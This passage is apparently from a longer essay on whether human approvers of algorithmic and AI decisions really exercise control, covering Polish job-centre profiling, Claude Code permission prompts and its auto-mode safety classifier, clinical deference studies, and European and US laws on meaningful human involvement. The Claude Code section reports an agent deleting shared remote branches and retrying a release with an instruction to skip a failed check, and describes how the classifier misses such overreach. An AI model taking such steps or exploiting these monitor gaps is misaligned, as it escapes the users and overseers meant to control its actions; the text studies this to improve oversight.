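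The effect of anticipation is hard to measure, even with presidential vetoes. Cameron calls it an open question whether the veto makes legislation more moderate overall, because there are no presidents without a veto to compare with the others. Institutions that use AI are better placed to measure the effect, because they can keep every draft and every version of the tool. If referees refused many drafts in the first year, the department changed the tool in response and refusals then became rare, the drop is decent evidence that the veto had an effect. If nobody ever refused anything, the record is equally consistent with a proposer that anticipates the approver perfectly and with an approver who doesn't read the drafts.

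## How people behave when they approve machine decisions

A high approval rate can mean that the approver agrees with the proposals, that the proposer has learned what the approver will accept, or that the approver isn't reading the proposals. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) described human oversight as a centrepiece of global efforts to regulate government algorithms. The easiest evidence of oversight for an agency to produce is a log of approvals, but the log may not show why the proposals were approved.

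Suppose three approvers each see 1,000 proposals and refuse 30.

| Approver | Faulty proposals she receives | Faulty ones she stops | Sound ones she refuses | Approval rate | Faulty ones that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a good proposer | 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 0 |
| Inattentive, with a poor proposer | 200 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 170 |
| Refuses at random | 100 | 3 | 27 | 97% | 97 |

A supervisor could tell careful, inattentive and random approvers apart by planting proposals she knows to be wrong and counting how many each approver stops. The careful approver would stop all of them, the inattentive one 15% and the random one 3%. The test also needs sound proposals, because an approver who refused everything would catch every error.

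Changes in workload also help to identify inattention. An approver who refuses fewer drafts on busy days than on quiet ones may be paying less attention, or the busy days may bring easier cases and therefore better drafts. An agency can rule out the second explanation by assigning cases at random. Nevada's department could run both tests fairly easily, since its trials on old appeals have already produced drafts with known faults.

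### Caseworkers in Poland

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a simple scoring program to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) describes how it worked. A caseworker interviewed the jobseeker at a computer, the program gave each answer between 0 and 8 points, and the total determined the profile. People in the third profile could apply for very little help.

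Caseworkers had the final say, but *Time to Question if We Should*, by Delobelle, Scott and colleagues, cites a 2015 report that staff accepted the automatic profile in 99.4% of cases. Other estimates of the correction rate are somewhat higher, though still below 4%.

According to Delobelle and colleagues, the system ran almost automatically even when counsellors knew that a profile was wrong. Counsellors lacked time, and some feared their supervisors. The procedure made both problems worse, because counsellors had to justify disagreeing with the system but not agreeing with it, and the system recorded every override.

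An approver may also notice an error and sign anyway. Planting errors would not distinguish her from a colleague who never looked, so a tester would have to ask her afterwards what she had seen. In an official evaluation that GISWatch cites, 44% of job-centre staff called the tool useless in their everyday work. That figure is striking beside an override rate of 0.6%, although people can find a tool useless without thinking its answers are wrong.

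The override rate also misses some of the caseworkers' influence. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, reports that many clerks treated the computer as the decision-maker, while others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment. Some adjusted the profile to suit the jobseeker, which they could do without an override because the caseworker entered about two-thirds of the 24 answers. A clerk who thought someone needed training could choose answers that led to the right profile, and the log would record an acceptance. This probably helped some people, but it made the result depend on which clerk they met.

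The ministry had much more influence than any clerk. It had tuned the formula so that about 60% of jobseekers would fall into the middle profile, and in 2015 it quietly raised the target to 70%. The ministry estimated that this would affect the classification of more than 10% of the unemployed, over fifteen times the share whose profiles staff openly corrected.

Caseworkers' refusals did not end the system either. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, campaigned against it and persuaded the country's Human Rights Commissioner to challenge it in the Constitutional Court. The court ruled against the profiling law in 2018, and the government stopped using the system a year later.

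### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can run commands and change files on a user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked most users for permission by default. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. It also warns of approval fatigue, in which people who approve many requests stop paying close attention to them. A later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), puts the approval rate at 97%.

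Refusals fell from 7% to 3%, but this is weak evidence that users had become less careful. Anthropic doesn't explain in its posts how it counted, and careful users would also approve more requests from a better agent. Most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges.

The 97% approval rate also covers only the prompts that people still see, so it leaves out anyone who has arranged never to be asked. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. People who are never asked have given up more control than people who click "approve" without reading.

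To find out how well people check, the company hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did not run anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command.

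Testers did worse as prompts accumulated, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably explains a good part of this decline. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The post does not say whether the timing of the command was random.

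Fatigue also doesn't explain most of the failures. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Perhaps they couldn't read the command, trusted the agent, or saw no reason to protect a codebase that wasn't theirs. Shorter sessions would not have helped with any of these. If the last explanation is right, the test is a poor guide to how programmers treat their own files, where a mistake would harm them. However, people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual.

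### Approving a plan and approving a step

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, thirteen times the rate at which they refuse individual permissions, so the same people are evidently able to refuse.

Several differences between the two requests probably contribute. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent will do, and the user knows what she wanted. A permission prompt may show a line of code whose effects she would have to work out. She sees few plans, but she can get dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. She also sees the plan before the work begins, when it is easy to change, whereas a prompt interrupts work in progress.

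Rejecting a plan also means something different from rejecting a command. A user who rejects a plan may just prefer another approach, so the 39% is better evidence that people direct the work than that they catch errors. Anthropic did not plant dangerous plans among the ordinary ones. Users might be just as bad at spotting harmful plans as harmful commands, and still reject many harmless plans they didn't like.

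An agent can take dangerous steps while carrying out a good plan. In one case from the company's internal records, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a piece of software). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine. In another case, a check failed before a new version of some software went live, and the agent tried again with an instruction to skip the check. Both users could have read and approved a plan without seeing the dangerous part.

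An approver therefore needs some say over the plan and some protection against the steps. Nevada's referee gets only a finished ruling, with no plan or series of steps to review. If the tool first prompted her to identify the disputed facts and the applicable statute, her decisions would be closer to the ones on which Claude Code users push back. Nobody appears to have tested this on benefit appeals.

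### Handing the steps to a classifier

Anthropic responded by taking most step approvals away from users. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of its paid plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user had already chosen another setting. In this mode a classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, decides which actions may run. In the test with planted commands, it blocked 937 of the 1,053. Anthropic's figures are enough to calculate how often people and the classifier agreed.

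| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed consent from both the tester and the classifier, 943 commands would have been stopped, six more than the classifier stopped alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it let through. On the whole, the commands that got past the classifier were also the hardest for people to spot. A second approver helps most by catching what the first one misses, which these testers rarely did.

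The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. All these figures come from the company, which was defending its new default and benefits when its agents run longer without interruption.

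The earlier post makes more cautious claims. The classifier starts with a quick filter that is instructed to block when in doubt, and a slower second stage then reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the second stage also raised the share that the classifier missed from 6.6% to 17%.

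In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly counted the user as having agreed to it. In one case, a user asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic writes that the classifier finds "approval-shaped evidence" and doesn't check whether the consent covers the action. A user approving the action herself would often know what she had meant, at least if she read the approval prompt.

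The same post calls auto mode arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and says it should not replace careful review of high-stakes infrastructure. The August post also recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves. Whether the classifier is an improvement for an institution therefore depends on whether its approvers behave more like the average clicker or a careful reader. The institution could find out by planting errors and checking whether approvers catch them.

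Auto mode changes both how well the limits work and who sets them. Users can add to the classifier's rules, but Anthropic wrote the defaults, and most people presumably keep them. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Users then get fewer requests, and they have more reason to read them because the requests come from sessions where something has gone wrong. But users are never told about actions that the classifier mistakenly allowed.

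### Experienced readers and wrong suggestions

Unlike the testers, who were checking commands for a stranger's project, doctors reading scans have years of training and a professional duty to get the answer right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

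| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The comparison does not include unaided readings, so part of each gap may come from correct suggestions improving the ratings rather than wrong ones making them worse. The radiologists were also responding to a simulated product, so the percentages would not apply directly in a hospital. Still, the pattern suggests that professional training may not protect an approver from an error presented with confidence.

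Having people make their own judgment before they see the machine's answer may reduce their deference to it. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that physicians and laypeople both deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. The effect was particularly strong among physicians when a language model's explanation came first. Approvers usually see the machine's answer first unless their institution changes the order.

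### When there is no error to catch

Planted errors can test approvers only when there is a right answer. Much expert work involves choosing between reasonable options, and the test would not detect an approver who always accepted the machine's choice in these cases.

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this situation in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by asking 50 specialists in causal analysis to work with Claude Code for about an hour on data from a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts had to estimate what an advisory programme for farms had achieved, then recommend extending or ending it. They faced four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option Claude Code would favour. It had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted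 it.

Analysts matched the agent's preference 86% of the time, compared with about half the time if they had ignored it. The agent's preference also made analysts who had already taken a side 53 percentage points more likely to abandon it. Forming an opinion first may reduce deference, but it was far from a reliable safeguard here.

A coin flip also set the agent's preference on the final recommendation, which was whether to extend the programme. This preference shifted analysts' recommendations by 17 points, a result that could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the agent's preferences on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This part of the analysis was exploratory. If it holds up, an analyst can resist the agent's advice on the final question and still reach the conclusion its earlier advice leads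 to.

That complicates the case for approving plans and leaving the steps to a machine. Choosing a productivity measure looks like a technical step, and a user might let an automated check approve it because it can't delete anything or leak a password. In this study, such steps largely determined the result, but none of them was the kind of action that a classifier for dangerous actions is designed to stop.

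More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Asking approvers what they noticed could therefore identify the Polish caseworker who signed a profile she knew was wrong, but it would probably miss an analyst who had come to think of the agent's reasons as her own.

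This is arguably not a failure, because the agent made honest arguments for reasonable options, and it is sensible to change your mind when a colleague makes a good case. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) presents the study as a question about who really makes such decisions, and does not treat the analysts' choices as mistakes. The problem arises when many people consult the same agent. Fifty analysts working alone would disagree about methods, and a reader who compared their reports could see that the answer was uncertain. If one agent nudged them all in the same direction, much of that disagreement would disappear without any new evidence.

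The trial was small, and the agent had instructions to argue for a side, which may have made it more persuasive than usual. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report, also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, so it is less certain that they fixed their questions before they had any data. The late registration probably doesn't explain an effect as large as the one on the four choices of method, but the result for the final recommendation deserves more caution.

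### Overrides that help and overrides that hurt

Refusing more often would not necessarily improve approvers' decisions. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes another experiment with radiologists, who worked with an AI tool that performed better than two-thirds of them. Access to its predictions did not improve their performance on average. They often overrode the tool when it was confident, and seemed not to know when to trust it and when to trust themselves. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of an article in the medical journal JAMA, also warns that a physician's supervision may sometimes make the result less accurate.

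The radiologists who read the mammograms trusted wrong suggestions, while those in this experiment distrusted good ones. An institution that rewarded overrides because of the mammogram results might therefore just replace mistaken approvals with mistaken refusals. It needs an approver who refuses more often when the machine is wrong than when it is right.

Some approvers have rejected mistaken machine advice outside the laboratory. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied staff who answered a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and decided which reports to investigate. A statistical tool gave each report a risk score, but for a time a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. The staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

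The tool was much simpler than today's AI agents, and it produced no arguments for its scores. The staff also had information that the tool lacked, because they had heard the caller's allegations and the score was based on administrative records. A caller's account of a hungry child could make a low score look suspicious even to someone who did not know how the tool calculated it. A tester looking at a single command, or a radiologist looking at the same scan as the machine, has much less separate information that could reveal an error.

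## How the law separates real from token human involvement

Courts and regulators seldom have an accidental experiment like the faulty scores in Allegheny County, so they usually have to judge whether a person took a real part in a decision by looking at job descriptions, training records and whatever the organisation chose to write down. In Europe, people's rights against automated decisions depend on that judgement.

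### Why a token reviewer is useful

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can also demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

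If a person takes part in the decision, none of this applies, although the rest of the regulation still does. Suppose two lenders use the same software to refuse loans, and one of them pays a clerk to click "confirm" on each refusal without reviewing it. If the click counts as taking part, that lender has fewer legal duties, and its customers lose the right to demand human intervention because a human is treated as having already intervened. They are worse off than the other lender's customers, who can still insist that somebody look at the file.

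European data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines warn organisations against "fabricating human involvement". They call for oversight that is more than "a token gesture", carried out by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. This language is close to Arnstein's, but the token participant is an employee rather than a citizen, and the citizen takes no part in the oversight.

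In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA had argued that it only calculated scores and that the lenders made the decisions. A person's signature at the end therefore doesn't prove that a human made the decision, and a very low override rate could become evidence against the organisation that reports it.

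### The Uber drivers' case

Uber closed the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal after accusing them of fraud. The drivers sued in Amsterdam, where the Uber company responsible for their data is based, arguing that software had in effect dismissed them.

In March 2021 the district court sided with Uber on this point, accepting its description of the process. Uber said that its software only raised a suspicion, which employees on a specialist risk team then investigated under written protocols, and that two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account. The drivers could say little to rebut this because they had never seen the team at work.

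The appeal court disagreed in April 2023, holding that Uber had not shown its employees' involvement to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and there was no sign that any of them had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. Messages that mentioned a specialised team did not prove what the team had done.

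Uber had described what its reviewers were supposed to do, but it lacked evidence of what they did in these cases. Useful evidence would have included notes on which records each reviewer opened, how long she spent on them and why she believed the accusation, as well as figures on how often the team cleared drivers whom the software had flagged. Uber's rule that two people must agree doesn't show that either of them checked the accusation, because each may assume that the other has.

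The judgment meant that Uber had failed to prove that the drivers were guilty or that its reviewers had been careful, and that it owed the drivers an explanation of how it had reached its decisions. It left open whether the drivers were innocent and whether the reviewers had been careless. In October 2023 a court found that Uber still hadn't complied properly and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

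### Britain's five criteria

Britain has since rewritten its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to a law firm's briefing, *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describes the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*). Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the result, and offer human intervention. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

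Silkie Carlo of the campaign group Big Brother Watch told a parliamentary committee that the Act had helped to "decimate" people's protections, as Computer Weekly reported. One benefit of the change is that an organisation that is allowed to automate a decision openly has less to gain from pretending that a person made it. But pretending can still help it avoid the safeguards and, where sensitive data is involved, a near-ban on automating the decision.

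Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), explains that involvement must be active and "not just a token gesture". It lists five things that the human should do or have:

- assess and review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
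- have the ability to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The human has to meet these criteria in every case, so occasional spot checks are not enough, and must act before the organisation applies the decision to anyone. Entering the data doesn't count as involvement. Neither does designing the system, because designers work long before there is a particular person to decide about. The ICO is stricter here than Laux, who would count developers as overseers in some cases. The organisation should also record how the human took part, evidence that Uber lacked.

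The criteria would have exposed most of the gaps in Uber's case, but they do not mention how much time the reviewer has, and they do not require her to hear from the person concerned or look beyond the data the system used. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a manager reviews the attendance data before issuing a warning. The ICO counts this review as meaningful. It may well be, if the manager knows the employee and asks what happened. But if he only confirms that the clock recorded five late arrivals, he will not discover the reason for them, such as a suspended bus route.

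Many organisations seem not to meet even this standard. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions, often without realising it, according to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

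The ICO (2026) took comments on the draft guidance until 29 May, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. The Act also lets ministers change, by regulation, what counts as meaningful involvement. In Philadelphia, this kind of control over the rules mattered more than anything the residents had negotiated.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported on AI on 14 September 2026 and concluded that Britain needs an AI bill to protect human rights. Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the committee, says in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the government missed the deadline for its reply and has made no commitments.

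### Corroboration in California

California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, restricts how employers use automated systems to discipline or dismiss people. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on such a system. If it relies "primarily" on one, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), lets that person use either the data behind the system's output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, peer reviews and witness interviews.

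An earlier version was more demanding. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, it required "an independent investigation" whenever an employer used a system's output to help make such a decision. The difference matters when the data is wrong. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a packer because her scanning rate fell by a third. The enacted text lets the employer check only the scan log, which would show whether the software misread it. But if her scanner was broken, the log would contain the same error, and the reviewer would discover it only by talking to her or a colleague.

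SB 947 is stronger on what happens after a reviewer rejects an output. If the reviewer concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to discipline or dismiss anyone. This gives the reviewer a binding veto over the output, though the employer could still act on other grounds. The employer also has to prove in court that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the system.

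But the law sets no minimum for the reviewer's training, seniority or time. It bans retaliation against employees who use their rights or help to enforce the law, but it is unclear whether this covers a reviewer who too often refuses to corroborate the AI's output. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which a large employer might find cheaper than a careful investigation.

Separate privacy regulations in California, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, are closer to the British approach. They apply when a business makes a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, summarises the three-part test for human involvement: the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. Like the GDPR, these regulations give businesses an incentive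 to have a reviewer who meets the test, because the regulations then do not apply to the decision.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's law on automated decisions, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, covers any system whose output "materially influences" a decision about matters such as jobs, housing, credit or public benefits, even if a human makes the decision. Under rules the state's attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026, a score or recommendation is presumed to have had that influence if the organisation reviewed it before or during the decision. An employer who claims the law doesn't apply because a human decided has to show that the human thought independently.

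The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) describes two definitions the attorney general's office considered for influence too small to count. The stricter one exempted only trifling or incidental influence, so an output with more influence than that was covered even if other factors mattered more. The looser one could exempt an output if independent factors played a much larger part. A test score that made up a fifth of a hiring decision would probably be covered under the stricter version but might be exempt under the looser one. The stricter version would also have counted a judgment the decision-maker recorded before seeing the output as evidence of independence.

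The adopted rules, as quoted in Staney's recruiting newsletter *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026), draw mostly on the looser version. An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker analysed substantial other information and had the authority, expertise and "time reasonably necessary" to do so. In the rules' example, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies, but he can probably rebut it if he can prove that he did this work. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

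Including time improves on the British criteria, but careful work on other evidence doesn't prove that the machine had no influence. The causal analysts in Herdagdelen and colleagues' experiment had the data, expertise, authority and time, and still mostly chose the methods that the agent favoured. In a comparable hiring decision, their employer would have had good evidence to rebut the presumption. A judgment recorded before the person saw the machine's output would be better evidence, because it would show whether she changed her mind.

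The rules also accept evidence that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the output. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an approver who refuses at random would produce it too.

Businesses objected that the presumption went further than the statute. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked the state to narrow the presumption and give companies at least twelve months to comply. Companies may get some of that time anyway. Staney reports that the rules are adopted but not yet final, and that a court order has paused enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

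Colorado's law might not cover a tool like Nevada's, even if a state agency counts as a business that deploys one. The Senate's amended version of the bill, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), defines automated decision-making technology to exclude tools that people use "solely" to summarise, draft or present information for human review. But a draft ruling on who should win is also a recommendation, so Google's tool probably counts as doing more than drafting, though a vendor would have an obvious reason to argue the opposite.

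### A second look after a refusal

In Colorado, people harmed by a covered system can also ask for "meaningful human review", as far as this is commercially reasonable. The Senate's text defines the reviewer as someone "designated by the deployer", the organisation that uses the system. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the primary evidence and not "default to the system output".

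The Colorado Department of Law's August 2026 draft of its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) went further. Under the draft, the reviewer should, where feasible, be neither the person who made the original decision nor that person's subordinate. Upper management must not steer the reviewer, and the organisation must protect the reviewer from retaliation. These safeguards address the fear of supervisors that helped keep Polish caseworkers from correcting profiles. The draft also barred automated systems from assisting in the review, and Staney reports that the adopted rules kept this ban.

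An example in the same draft shows how little such a review may involve. A shopper applies for a store's credit card at the till, and the system refuses her. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly and that the shopper's credit score was below the store's threshold. The refusal stands, and the reviewer doesn't have to look at any other evidence. That is reasonable for a store card. But if the shopper objects that the threshold is too high, the reviewer confirms only that the store applied it correctly.

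### Oversight as a design requirement

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

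These duties were to apply from August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments move the date to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

| Rule | What a human's involvement changes | What the human must do or have |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR and UK rules | Takes the decision outside the rules on automated decisions | Authority, competence and a real review of the case |
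| California's SB 947 | Lets an employer rely mainly on a system to discipline or dismiss | Corroborate the output, possibly from the system's own data |
| Colorado's presumption | Can help to show that the output did not matter | Analyse other evidence, with enough time, authority and expertise |
| EU AI Act | Nothing; high-risk systems need oversight in any case | The ability to understand, override and stop the system |

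The AI Act avoids the GDPR's perverse incentive because adding a person doesn't release anyone from other duties. Its weakness is that the ability to override can exist on paper and in the software without anyone using it.

### Whether requiring a human makes things worse

Green, who reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, thinks such laws may do harm. He argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, such as spotting a system's errors and knowing when to override it. The requirement for human oversight then makes a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, that person takes the blame for a system she did not choose and could not correct.

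Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit their case for public review and approval. He doesn't propose removing people from decisions. None of the tests above explicitly requires an organisation to show that its reviewers catch errors, for instance by planting some in the cases they review.

A defender of the existing laws can reply that institutions buy these systems whether or not the law requires a reviewer. Without the requirement, people would face the same software with fewer legal rights to enforce. The Allegheny staff also show that Green's pessimism about human ability doesn't hold everywhere.

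The Uber case partly supports both sides. For two years the company successfully defended its decisions by describing its risk team, much as Green would predict. The drivers then defeated that defence under the same legal standard, which they could not have done if the law had disregarded human involvement. On balance, the case favours keeping the requirement for human involvement but not treating it as a reason to approve a system. Enforcement also depends on somebody suing, and most people who lose an account or a benefit will not spend years in court to find out who read their file.

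### Authority over a case

If the law worked perfectly, every reviewer would have the training, time, evidence and courage to overrule the machine. Nevada's referee would probably pass most of these tests already. The claimant would get a fairer decision from her than from a clerk who clicks "confirm", and that matters a great deal.

It would still not give the claimant any power over how the state decides appeals. Each test concerns the reviewer's authority over a case, and the organisation using the system always chooses the reviewer. Even Colorado's August draft, which went furthest in freeing the reviewer from her managers, did not make her answerable to the people whose cases she decides. Perhaps it should not in individual cases, since a reviewer whom claimants could dismiss would hardly be impartial. But these laws also give the people affected no say in decisions made before any case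 arises, such as whether to use the system, what it should look for and where to set the threshold. The drivers who won in Amsterdam gained a right to know how Uber had judged them, but Uber could still decide what its software treats as fraud.

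## Approval rights over AI held by citizens and workers

Unlike Uber's drivers, some people have a say over software before anyone uses it on them. Employees in Germany have this say through the works councils they elect, and residents of some American cities through their city councils. Researchers and AI companies have also asked thousands of people how AI systems should behave, but hardly any of those people could refuse a system they disliked.

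### Participation in AI research

Projects that call themselves participatory have mostly asked people about details, as Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) found in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*. They reviewed 80 research papers and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. Participants helped design the user interface in all 80 projects. They helped shape the system's scope and purpose in only eight, and they could influence the model itself, for example its decision threshold, in only eight. None of the projects let participants rule out AI.

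That zero is less damning than it looks, because the review covered papers that described the design of an AI system. A community that turned AI down at the first meeting would not have produced such a paper. The other figures don't have this problem. Project leaders picked the participants in 74 of the 80 cases, and 57 of the 68 projects that asked people for preferences or values did so only once, which is consultation in Arnstein's terms. One interviewee, who said that "participatory" could mean two hours, defended such brief involvement as "better than nothing".

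In *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) heard similar accounts of commercial AI labs. They interviewed nine practitioners and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023, and concluded that participation in the labs gave the public no decision-making power. One practitioner recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Most interviewees had volunteered because they already knew about public participation, so the rest of the industry was probably doing even less.

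Groves and colleagues also placed the methods practitioners mentioned on Arnstein's ladder, with citizens' juries under citizen power and surveys under nonparticipation. Arnstein, however, counted surveys as consultation. A jury whose verdict the company can ignore belongs on that rung too.

Both studies describe the field as it was in 2023 or earlier, and researchers have since tried to adapt the ladder to AI. In *Position: The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue that people should have a right to shape and govern the systems that affect them. Their ladder has four tiers, from lowest to highest: people are only consumers, companies take some feedback, governments regulate, and citizens control the systems. The tiers depend more on who is in charge than on what the affected people can do. Nevada's appeals tool would presumably belong in the government tier, above tools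 from companies that consult their users, even though claimants have no say over it.

Mushkani and colleagues draw lessons from nine projects, ranging from medical diagnosis to machine translation for African languages. Most produced data, designs or advice. In the WeBuildAI project, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations helped design an algorithm for allocating donations. In a test on past data, the algorithm sent more donations to poor communities with little access to food than human staff had. Only the Māori Data Sovereignty Initiative comes close to an approval right, because the community controls the sharing of its language data. This case suggests that people can refuse more easily when they hold something a developer needs, though nine chosen examples can't show how common such control is.

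Most people whose work trains AI have no such control. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers, and proposed a ladder with three rungs: being informed, consenting, and having agency, or the capacity to shape the outcome. They argue that each rung requires the ones below it. One interviewee, an unpaid moderator of an online community, knew that AI companies trained on its content, but could only accept this or leave. Another, who had clinical expertise, labelled therapy sessions for a mental health company and could turn down a distressing session and get a different one. Both women could refuse, but the moderator's alternative was much worse. Consent, as Ajmani and colleagues use the term, concerns a person's own contribution, so even the labeller's right to refuse gave her no veto over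 the finished system.

European law does little to push companies further. In *Participatory AI and the EU AI Act*, Ullstein, Jarvers and colleagues examined the Act's 180 recitals, which explain the law but are not binding. Twelve suggested some form of participation by users or affected people. Eight of these were about informing them, and five suggested consulting or involving them (one did both). The binding articles contain almost none of this consultation. One recital says that organisations "could involve relevant stakeholders" when they assess a system's effects on fundamental rights, but the article requiring the assessment does not mention participation. The only article that explicitly calls for participation concerns voluntary codes of conduct. The Act requires employers to tell workers that they will be subject to a high-risk system, but does not require the workers' agreement.

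### Public input to AI companies

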